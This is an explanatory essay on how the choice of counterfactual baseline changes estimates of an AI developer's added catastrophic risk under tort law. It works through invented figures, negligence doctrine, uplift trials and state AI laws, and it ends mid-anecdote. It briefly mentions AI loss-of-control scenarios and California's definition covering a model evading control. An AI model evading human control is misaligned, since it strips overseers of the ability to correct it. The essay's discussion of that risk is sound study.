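# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for an AI developer's added catastrophic risk

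## Added risk and why a court might have to put a number on it

An AI developer's added catastrophic risk is the extra expected harm from catastrophes that results from the developer acting as it did instead of some other way. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. To calculate the added risk, an analyst estimates the expected harm in the actual world and in the baseline, an alternative world in which the developer behaved differently, then subtracts the second estimate from the first.

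The choice of baseline determines much of how large the added risk will look, even before anyone examines the model. One baseline assumes that the developer never releases its model. Another assumes that it releases the same model with reasonable care, which on the economic reading of the law means taking precautions until no further safety step would reduce expected harm by more than the step costs. A third assumes that the developer followed industry custom, meaning what firms in its business ordinarily do.

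AI companies use the term marginal risk for comparisons of this kind. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define it as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and contrast it with absolute risk, which is the total. The baselines they list are human performance on a task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They do not list reasonable care, the baseline courts usually apply in lawsuits over carelessness. A company in its safety report and a court in its judgment could therefore both refer to the risk a developer added and mean quite different amounts.

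### The subtraction

When a catastrophe would do the same amount of damage in both worlds, the formula is

added risk = (probability in the actual world − probability in the baseline world) × loss

If the developer's alternative conduct would also have made the catastrophe smaller, one multiplies each probability by its own loss first and subtracts afterwards.

Expected harm is an average of possible harms weighted by probability, and very unlikely events can dominate it. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil gave the example of an AI system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths. Extinction is a hundred times less likely, but with eight billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting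 anyone who would have been born later.

### The legal terms

A tort is an act or omission, other than a breach of contract, that wrongfully harms someone and for which the victim can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the right leg instead of the left. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. Judges built much of it case by case, so it covers a new technology even before any legislature has passed a statute about it.

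Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a legally recognised injury. Courts usually keep the question of breach narrow. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done.

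Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even after taking every sensible precaution. Sellers of defective products face a form of it, and so do people who blast with dynamite or keep wild animals. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil argues that the law should treat the development of frontier AI systems the same way. Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and he mostly defends keeping it that way. If software counts as a product, the rules on defective products would also apply, but state courts have not clearly resolved whether it does.

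Under either rule the plaintiff must show causation. In a negligence case this includes cause in fact, which means that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. (A separate requirement, proximate cause, excludes injuries that are too remote or unforeseeable.) Cause in fact already involves comparing the actual world with an imagined one. As Strassfeld (1992) explains in *If*, saying that negligence caused a harm usually means that the harm does not occur in an imagined world where the defendant was not negligent. One of Strassfeld's examples is a parent's claim that a son would not have drowned in the defendants' swimming pool if they had stationed a lifeguard there. The imagined world still contains the pool. In ordinary cases courts leave that world unstated without difficulty. Added risk rests on the same comparison, made with probabilities, and it makes sense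 even when no harm has yet occurred.

A plaintiff who wins can recover compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. For example, someone who negligently does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property may owe the neighbour $3,000. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they reserve these for especially bad conduct. Weil describes the present threshold as malice or recklessness.

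In an ordinary suit, a jury puts a value on the injury and doesn't need to value the risk that preceded it. But a catastrophe could leave nobody able to sue, or cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, Weil told Filan, and Ramakrishnan, who opposes strict liability for these harms, agrees that the worst of them would bankrupt even the richest developer. Some scholars, including Weil, would therefore have courts charge developers for catastrophic risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases over smaller harms that could have been much worse. Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), acknowledges that US law has no precedent for basing punitive damages on harms that never happened. A court that adopted the proposal would need to put a number on the risk, and it would also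 need a baseline if it charged only for the risk the developer added.

### An invented example

This example is hypothetical, and its figures don't estimate any real company's risk. A developer releases a powerful model when rivals have released similar ones. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion in every scenario considered here. In the actual world, its annual chance is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent. If the developer had matched its rivals' precautions, the chance would have been 19 in 10,000, and with reasonable care it would have been 14. If the developer had stayed out of the market and its rivals had gone ahead, it would have been 12. Without modern AI, it would have been 5, because people could cause the same disaster by older means.

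Each chance in 10,000 is worth $100 million a year, since $1 trillion divided by 10,000 is $100 million. The rest is subtraction.

| World | Yearly chance per 10,000 | Expected harm per year | Added risk against this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deployment | 20 | $2 billion | (nothing subtracted) |
| Developer matches its rivals' precautions | 19 | $1.9 billion | $100 million |
| Same deployment with reasonable care | 14 | $1.4 billion | $600 million |
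| No deployment by this developer, rivals deploy | 12 | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| No modern AI | 5 | $500 million | $1.5 billion |

Two experts could agree on every probability in the table and still give a jury figures that differ by a factor of fifteen.

The absolute risk of $2 billion is an average. Over 10,000 such years, the catastrophe would happen about 20 times and cause a $1 trillion loss each time, so the loss in any one year would be either $1 trillion or nothing. The $2 billion is also not a sensible measure of what this developer did, because $500 million of it would exist without modern AI and a further $700 million would exist if the rivals alone had deployed. A charge for absolute risk would make the developer pay for both amounts.

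Two rows have no deployment because "no deployment" can mean removing one company's model or removing the whole technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same distinction between a "pre-AI" baseline, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. According to its review of published safety policies, developers don't consistently specify which they use. In the invented case, the choice of baseline changes the answer from $800 million to $1.5 billion.

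The $100 million figure is small for a different reason, which is that the rivals are careless too. Their precautions would have reduced the chance of a catastrophe by only 1 in 10,000, while reasonable care would have reduced it by 6 in 10,000, so a developer looks nearly blameless when compared with them.

The $800 million also has two parts. Reasonable care would have lowered the chance from 20 to 14, which accounts for $600 million. The remaining $200 million, from 14 down to 12, is residual risk, which the deployment adds even when the developer is as careful as the law requires. On the economic reading of reasonable care, each precaution it requires averts more harm than it costs, so together they must cost less than $600 million a year. Any further precaution against the remaining $200 million, apart from keeping the model off the market, would cost more than it saved.

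A real court would not have numbers this certain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found limited research on how to measure frontier AI risk, and no relevant historical data for some of the gravest possibilities, such as losing control of an AI system. It warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. It also reports some progress, including a framework that breaks a scenario into a sequence of events, estimates what would happen without AI, and combines estimates for the separate steps into an overall risk. Researchers have applied this framework to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

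Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because a comparison can be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. This is true for some errors but not others. If an analyst overstates the background danger by 3 in 10,000 in every world, the error cancels, since 23 minus 17 is still 6. But if the analyst's method doubles every probability, the calculation becomes 40 minus 28, and the analyst reports $1.2 billion instead of the correct $600 million. Small gaps are the most sensitive to error. If the estimates for the actual world and the industry-practice world can each be off by 2 in 10,000, independently of each other, a true gap of 1 may disappear or come out negative.

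### What the developer changed, what it did wrong and what it should pay

Arguments about added risk often confuse three separate questions. One is the causal question of what the developer's conduct changed. The natural comparison is with a world in which this developer did not deploy and everyone else did as they would have done, and the difference is $800 million a year. That figure does not imply fault, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution would still have made a difference of $200 million.

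The right comparison depends on which part of the developer's conduct was careless. If the developer took too little care in releasing the model, the comparison is with a careful release, and the answer is $600 million. Strassfeld warns that some counterfactuals are plausible but irrelevant because their "if" clause has no legal significance. For example, the boy would not have drowned if the swimming pool had never existed, but that does not help a parent whose complaint is about the missing lifeguard. It would help only if opening the pool at all was careless, and Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how readily a court could find that releasing an AI model at all was careless. The $100 million figure, which uses industry practice as the baseline, measures how far the developer fell behind its rivals rather than how far it fell short of reasonable care. The two would be the same if courts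 judged developers as they generally judge doctors, who, the Congressional Research Service notes, have a duty to meet the standard prevailing in the medical community.

What the developer should pay depends on the liability rule and the purpose of the payment, so neither answer settles it. Under strict liability the developer's care is no defence, which is a reason to include the $200 million of residual risk. That reason is much weaker under negligence. A sober, attentive driver also puts pedestrians at some risk on every trip and owes nothing for it. A payment meant to punish could exceed $600 million, while one meant only to compensate would be zero until somebody got hurt. Someone can therefore consistently accept that the deployment added $800 million of risk and deny that the developer owes that much, or anything.

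## Comparing with a world in which the model was never deployed

A natural way to find out what a deployment changed is to imagine that it never happened. This requires deciding whether other companies' models disappear too. In the invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 20 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 if they do, but only to 12 in 10,000 if they don't.

The rivals are responsible for the difference of 7 in 10,000 between those worlds, because their models would add that risk even if this developer had stayed out of the market. A court that measured every company against a world without AI would charge for the same increase repeatedly. With four such companies, it could collect $6 billion for $1.5 billion of added expected harm. Part of the 7 could still trace back to the developer if its earlier work helped the rivals build their models, for instance because they copied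 something it had published. But that part would result from the earlier work, not from this deployment.

The world without modern AI is still worth estimating, because a legislature that wants to know how much the whole technology has changed the risk needs the difference of 15. A court needs the difference of 8 to see how much one company's release changed the risk.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

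In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen worry mainly that a post-AI baseline, unlike a pre-AI one, moves. Each release can raise the baseline for the next, so every model can look safe enough by itself while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on how far an AI system may increase the likelihood of a given harm. Suppose a regulator lets each release add up to $150 million a year in expected harm. The yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 5 in 10,000, and fifteen models are released in turn, each adding 1 in 10,000, or $100 million in expected harm. Each release is within the limit when compared with the models already on the market, but together they raise the chance to 20 in 10,000. If the regulator had applied the same limit to the total increase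 since before AI, the second release would have exceeded it.

The increase can also compound. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. This would happen if the limit were a percentage of the existing risk. If each release could raise the existing chance by 10 percent, the chance would double about every seven releases, and fifteen releases would raise it from 5 in 10,000 to nearly 21 in 10,000.

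The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this process "risk creep". It adds that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. But it also says that a baseline fixed at a past date could hold a company back while less careful competitors go ahead, and that such a baseline doesn't account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

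We can avoid the second problem by comparing today's world with the same world minus modern AI, rather than with the actual world of 2023. Suppose that cheaper laboratory equipment had raised the chance of a catastrophe without AI from 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to 5 in 10,000 today. Someone who used 2023 as the baseline would wrongly attribute the extra 1 in 10,000 to AI. Today's world without modern AI also has the cheaper equipment, so comparing with it excludes that increase.

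Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. None of this requires them to abandon the post-AI baseline. The fifteenth release in the example really did add only 1 in 10,000, and that is the correct answer to a question about the fifteenth release. It just can't show whether a total of 20 is tolerable. Nor does a post-AI baseline always make one company's contribution tiny. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so that on a naive division each one's share would be between a tenth and a third of the total. (Dividing the risk like this is naive partly because contributions can overlap.)

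Open-weight models make the shift in the baseline permanent. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. An open-weight model therefore belongs in the post-AI baseline for every later release.

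The estimate also depends on whether the analyst imagines that the developer never released the model or that it withdraws the model today. For a closed model, these two scenarios may lead to similar risks next year. For an open-weight model they don't, because copies stay in circulation after the developer takes down the download. An analyst who imagined a withdrawal would therefore find almost no added risk. Measuring the effect of the release requires a comparison with a world in which the developer never released the weights.

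### What uplift trials measure

Researchers estimate part of the difference between these worlds with uplift trials. They randomly assign people to two groups. One group gets AI models, while the control group, which represents the baseline world, has only the internet. The researchers then compare how well the groups do at tasks that matter for some kind of catastrophe.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no protocol,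 and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

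The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

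Other outcomes tended to favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. In an additional analysis pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

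This trial is evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it does not show that AI adds no risk. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Because the researchers blocked AI from every company, the trial's control group represents the world with a chance of 5 in the example rather than the world with 12. The other group had models from three companies, so the result doesn't measure any single developer's contribution. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group every model on the market and a second group every model except the one in question. People in the second group would turn to rival models, as real users would, so the difference between the groups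 would probably be much smaller and the trial would need many more people.

Several things remain unmeasured. Experts may gain more than novices because, as Hong and colleagues suggest, they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Developers have released far more capable models since the summer of 2025. The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. And researchers can't observe an event that happens a few times in 10,000 years in a trial with 153 people. Even with a precise figure for uplift, an analyst would need to know how many people attempt an attack and how many of them the police stop.

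The effect of AI looks much larger when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who learn to use the models well could gain more. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the laboratory trial, but physical skill plausibly remained a barrier in that trial, where both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

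### From uplift to a yearly chance

An analyst needs a model of the whole chain of events to turn uplift into a yearly chance of catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its estimates for the world without language models on historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment.

The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst combines the steps. If an attack had four independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise about fourfold, enough to go from 5 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. But the laboratory trial does not support this kind of compounding. Three independent steps would multiply success by about 2.9, whereas the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues puts the ratio for the three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that the few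 people skilled enough to finish all three tasks would often have managed without AI.

Loss of control is a special case because without advanced AI there is no AI system to lose control of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore treats these scenarios as having no baseline in the usual sense. All of the risk counts as added relative to a pre-AI world, but only some of it does relative to a world that still contains rivals' models, because a rival could lose control of its own system.

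*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same approach to cyberattacks. It compares a world without significant use of AI to one in which all the attackers in a scenario make full use of it, so it also measures the effect of the whole industry. The best available methods therefore mostly help to estimate the 15 in the example, and estimating the 8 requires further assumptions about the rivals.

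### Baselines in a company policy and in state law

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) uses a pre-AI baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore cross the threshold even if a rival's model already does the same work. The policy's threshold for non-novel weapons refers to significant help but doesn't specify a reference world.

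The footnote helps to determine when stronger protections are due, but not how much risk is acceptable once they are in place. To judge that, Anthropic promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is relatively small. The policy also allows arguments that rely on competitors' risks, with extra disclosure.

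OpenAI has used a similar comparison. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes an OpenAI threshold that depends on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" relative to unlimited access to a baseline of tools. As with Anthropic's footnote, the result depends on which tools are in the baseline.

California's SB 53 is a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

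The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in substantially similar form, but only if the other source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. For information, this is close to a pre-AI baseline. It is less clear whether a developer can point to a chatbot's answer that somebody has posted on a public website.

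The exclusion is narrower than a full comparison with a world without AI because it covers only information, and a model can help in other ways. The control group in the laboratory trial had the public internet and still tended to get less far through the procedures. A model's comments on a photograph of the user's own experiment, for example, probably have no close public equivalent. The exclusion also removes some risks from the definition altogether but doesn't reduce the others by the amount that would exist anyway.

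The wording seems to have come from political compromise more than from a theory of causation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition. The same wording appears in the amendment to New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate and in the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. California's definition applies only to its own chapter, so a court hearing a tort suit would not have to use it as a baseline.

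### What the no-deployment baseline charges for

This baseline is attractive because it captures everything the deployment changed, and nobody has to identify a missing precaution or agree on what reasonable care would have been. It also counts effects that reduce risk. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run open-weight models on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. If the model had never been deployed, attackers and defenders would both have lacked a tool, so the added risk is the net effect of both having it.

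This becomes a drawback when a court decides how much someone must pay. Charging for the whole $800 million in the example would include the $200 million of residual risk, which is easier to justify under strict liability than under negligence.

### Predicting what users and rivals would have done

The other difficulty is that the world with only the rivals' models is imaginary, and its risk depends on what people would do in it. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 10 in 10,000 if this developer were absent and all its users gave up AI. The developer's users then account for the other 10 in 10,000 in the actual world. The example's figure of 12 assumes that a fifth of their risk would move to rival models. Other assumptions give very different answers.

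| Share of the users' risk that moves to rivals | Yearly chance per 10,000 without the developer | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $1 billion |
| One fifth | 12 | $800 million |
| Half | 15 | $500 million |
| All | 20 | $0 |

The share of risk that moves to other models may differ from the share of users who switch. Someone planning an attack may search harder for a substitute than someone who wants help with email. The substitute may also be less capable or have stronger safeguards. For accidents such as bad health advice, Williams and colleagues expect the risk to grow with the number of users, so the comparison also depends on how many people would stop using AI altogether. They also point out that someone could combine two models with slightly different abilities and do more harm than with either alone. In that case, removing one model reduces the risk even if the other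 is almost as capable.

Rivals might behave differently too. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If the effect were large enough, the chance of a catastrophe without the developer would exceed 20 in 10,000, and its added risk would be negative. This is possible, but every developer has an interest in believing it, and the policy doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. A court could learn something about switching from what users did during an outage or a temporary withdrawal, but not much about what rivals would have built over several years.

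Under some of these predictions, the no-deployment figure is even smaller than the expected harm from the developer's carelessness. If half the risk moved to rivals, the chance of catastrophe without the developer would be 15 in 10,000. A release with reasonable care would have lowered it slightly, to 14, but the actual, careless release raised it to 20. The developer therefore added $500 million a year in expected harm compared with no deployment, and $600 million compared with a careful release.

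## Comparing with the precaution the developer left out

A court hearing a negligence case imagines a world that still contains the developer, its model and its rivals, and adds an untaken precaution, a specific safety step that the developer could have taken and didn't. The court still has to guess at some of the effects of that step, since a user whom the developer turned away might go to a rival. But predicting those effects is easier than predicting what the market would look like without the developer.

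The plaintiff chooses which untaken precaution to allege, and that choice largely settles the baseline. In *Proximate Cause Decoded*, the law professor Mark Grady explains that leaving out that same precaution must have been a breach of duty, a cause in fact of the harm and a proximate cause of it. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a missing filter to prove carelessness and then switch to a missing lock to prove causation.

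### Weighing the precaution's cost

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an opinion by the federal judge Learned Hand. In 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier while its attendant was ashore. The untaken precaution was keeping the attendant on board. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L).

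Taken literally, P × L is the whole expected harm. But Grady notes in *Causation and Foreseeability* (2013) that when Hand applied the formula to the barge, he compared the burden of one specific precaution with the risk it would have removed. The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose a developer has already lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe to 14 in 10,000, and a further safety step would cost $300 million a year and lower the chance to 13 in 10,000. The whole expected harm is $1.4 billion a year, so on the literal reading the developer would have to take the step. Under the method Hand used, it would not have to, because the step would remove only $100 million of expected harm a year.

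The court judges the precaution from the defendant's position before the accident, using the information about the risk that was reasonably apparent then. For a model release, this would include published research and the developer's own test results, but not a weakness that nobody discovered until a year later.

Hand's formula is a better guide to what reasonable care would have been than to who will win a lawsuit. In *The American Negligence Rule* (2019), Grady reports that American courts often let juries forgive objectively negligent conduct, such as a driver's failure to check a blind spot or a surgeon's failure to remove a sponge.

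### Asking what the precaution would have changed

After breach, the next question is cause in fact. Robertson's *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* explains how to frame it. The court identifies the injury and the conduct that the plaintiff calls negligent. It then imagines a world in which the defendant's conduct is changed just enough to make it non-negligent, and everything else stays the same. It asks whether the victim would, more likely than not, have escaped the injury in that world. For example, a man who hurts himself by misusing a product may sue the manufacturer for failing to warn him, but he will probably lose if he admits that he wouldn't have read a warning.

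When the court changes nothing else, it still has to consider how people would have reacted to the correction, because those reactions are consequences of it. If a filter had blocked an attacker's request, the attacker might have rephrased it, tried another model or given up. But the court may not also imagine a better police force or a more careful rival.

Grady uses one diagram to explain breach and cause in fact. The horizontal axis shows how much precaution a driver takes in a school zone, so moving to the right means driving more slowly. One curve shows how much risk each further reduction in speed would remove, and another shows the burden it would place on the driver. Reasonable care is the point where the curves cross. A driver going 45 miles per hour is to the left of that point, and the area under the risk curve between the two is the expected harm from negligence. The area under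 the curve to the right of the crossing point is the expected harm that would remain even if the driver took reasonable care. Courts call these remaining accidents unavoidable, although a driver could avoid most of them by driving at one mile per hour.

After an accident, the court has to decide which area it belongs to. Suppose the speeding car hits a jaywalking child and leaves a 90-foot skid mark. Grady treats the mark as clear evidence that the child would have been safe if the driver had kept to a reasonable speed. But if the child was hiding behind a bush and jumped out right in front of the car, a reasonable speed would have made no difference. The driver was just as negligent in both cases but usually owes nothing in the second.

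For an AI developer, the skid mark might correspond to a log showing that the attackers typed plain requests an ordinary filter would have blocked, and the darting child to an attacker whose trick no reasonable filter could have caught. Under strict liability, the developer would pay in both cases.

### Pricing the missing precautions

In the invented example, the developer could have taken three further precautions. It could have used a full misuse filter to check requests and answers for dangerous content, vetted customers' identities more strictly before giving them access to the riskiest capabilities, and had staff read a large sample of conversations.

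| Precaution, added in this order | Extra cost per year | Yearly chance per 10,000 | Expected harm removed per year | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full misuse filter | $20 million | From 20 to 16 | $400 million | Yes |
| Stronger vetting | $130 million | From 16 to 14 | $200 million | Yes |
| Third step | $300 million | From 14 to 13 | $100 million | No |

A careful developer would have stopped after the second precaution, having spent $150 million a year to remove $600 million of expected harm.

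If the plaintiff complains only about the filter, the court compares 20 with 16 and the added risk is $400 million. If the plaintiff also complains about the vetting, the court compares 20 with 14 and the added risk is $600 million. In the first case the developer is still careless in the baseline, because it has a filter but doesn't vet its customers properly. So comparing with an untaken precaution is the same as comparing with reasonable care only if the plaintiff names every required precaution the developer left out. A plaintiff who doesn't know about the poor vetting will understate the added risk by a third.

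The order matters when precautions overlap. Some dangerous users would both fail the vetting and trip the filter. Suppose that vetting alone would have lowered the chance from 20 to 17, and the filter alone would have lowered it to 16, while both together would still have lowered it to 14. Vetting is then worth $300 million a year if the developer adds it first and $200 million if it adds it second. The filter is worth $400 million if added first and $300 million if added second. Someone who measured each precaution separately against the actual world and added the results would get $700 million, which is $100 million too much. The court can avoid this error by measuring both precautions together.

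Overlap can also affect whether leaving out a precaution was negligent. If vetting cost $250 million instead of $130 million, it would be worth buying without the filter but not with it. The sensible approach is to choose the combination with the largest benefit after costs, which here would be the filter alone.

Other precautions work only in combination. Software that flags suspicious accounts and employees who review the flags each achieve little without the other. A plaintiff who named only one of them might fail to show that it would have prevented anything.

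### Stacking precautions together

*Accidents and Aggregates*, by the law professor Lee Anne Fennell, examines what happens when a plaintiff treats several omitted steps as one. In one example, a cricket ball leaves a club's unfenced field seven feet ten inches up and hits a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have stopped the ball. It would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so leaving it out looks negligent. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and prevented $1,100 of harm, while the last two would have cost $200 and prevented only $100. A careful club would therefore have built a six-foot fence, and the ball would still have gone over it.

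Under Robertson's steps, the club is not liable. Fennell, drawing on earlier work by Grady, argues that it should be, because the plaintiff may treat the eight-foot fence as a single precaution that was worth its cost compared with what the club actually did. A club with a five-foot fence would be safer from such a claim, because in Fennell's more detailed version of the example, raising the fence to eight feet would cost $300 and prevent only $275 of harm. The further a defendant falls short of reasonable care, the more the plaintiff can combine into a single precaution.

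The same thing can happen with the AI developer. All three precautions together would cost $450 million a year and remove $700 million of expected harm, so the bundle passes the cost test even though the third precaution fails it alone. If the developer had installed the filter, the other two would cost $430 million a year and remove only $300 million of expected harm. The plaintiff would then have to drop the third precaution and complain only about the missing vetting.

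Fennell lets plaintiffs combine omitted precautions only if they are so closely related that it would typically be hard to tell which of them would have prevented the accident. A plaintiff couldn't combine a cricket club's failure to maintain the brakes on its car with its failure to build a higher fence, because the two are unrelated. For an AI developer, a filter and a more thorough review of conversations might qualify, but a filter and better locks on the server room probably would not.

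The case for bundling depends mostly on incentives and on saving courts from having to find the exact level of reasonable care. Fennell sees the limit on a careful defendant's liability as a benefit that defendants earn by taking full care, so a careless defendant has no automatic right to it. The legal scholar Richard Wright, whom Fennell cites, says that courts have consistently limited liability to injuries caused by the negligent part of the defendant's conduct. Even if Fennell is right about who should pay, carelessness still added $600 million of risk in the example, not $700 million, because a careful developer would have left out the third step too.

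Precautions can also replace one another. Fennell illustrates this with a stylised version of the barge case. A daytime bargee costs $100 and prevents $120 of expected harm. Adding a night-shift bargee would cost another $100 and prevent only $85 more, so an owner who already has a daytime bargee can reasonably refuse. But a single bargee living on board would cost $180 and prevent $205. That is $80 more than the daytime bargee costs and $85 more harm prevented, so the owner should have hired the live-in bargee instead. Similarly, a developer with a weak filter might be right that adding a second would cost too much, but still be negligent for not buying a better one to begin with.

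Mistakes in carrying out a precaution complicate the comparison further. Courts tend to judge a machine by its overall design and a person by what they did at the moment that led to the accident. If a good filter misses a dangerous request, the plaintiff has to show that a better filter would have been worth its cost. But if an employee's attention lapses and they approve a dangerous customer, a jury may find negligence even when the vetting process is as good as it should be. In a real case, the developer could therefore be liable for some of the harm that the example counts as residual risk.

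### Proving that care would have prevented the harm

In an ordinary lawsuit, the plaintiff has to prove that care would probably have prevented the particular event. Suppose the catastrophe happens and nobody can tell how. If reasonable care would have lowered its probability from 20 in 10,000 to 14 in 10,000, the probability that care would have prevented it is 30 percent. The plaintiff loses, even though carelessness added $600 million a year in expected harm.

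Evidence that the attackers used this developer's model could change the result. Suppose, as before, that the developer's users account for 10 of the 20, and that the missing precautions would have affected only those 10. With that evidence, the probability that reasonable care would have prevented the catastrophe is 60 percent, which is enough. If the plaintiff had complained about the filter alone, the probability would have been 40 percent, which is too low.

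This all-or-nothing rule can be wrong in the same direction every time. Fennell discusses what the legal scholar Saul Levmore calls "recurring misses", in which negligence causes 40 out of every 100 accidents but the defendant never pays, because the probability that negligence caused any given plaintiff's accident falls short of 50 percent. If negligence caused 60 of the 100, the defendant would pay for all of them. In the AI example, if the developer paid every judgment in full, it would owe an average of $1 billion a year if plaintiffs named both precautions, and nothing if they named only the filter. Neither amount matches the risk that the missing precautions added, which is $600 million for both and $400 million for the filter. A charge based on the change in probability would avoid this error.

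Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof. In 1961 Morris Haft and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs, California, and nobody saw it happen. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there wasn't one, and it had done neither. The motel argued that a sign would have made no difference, because the lack of a lifeguard was obvious.

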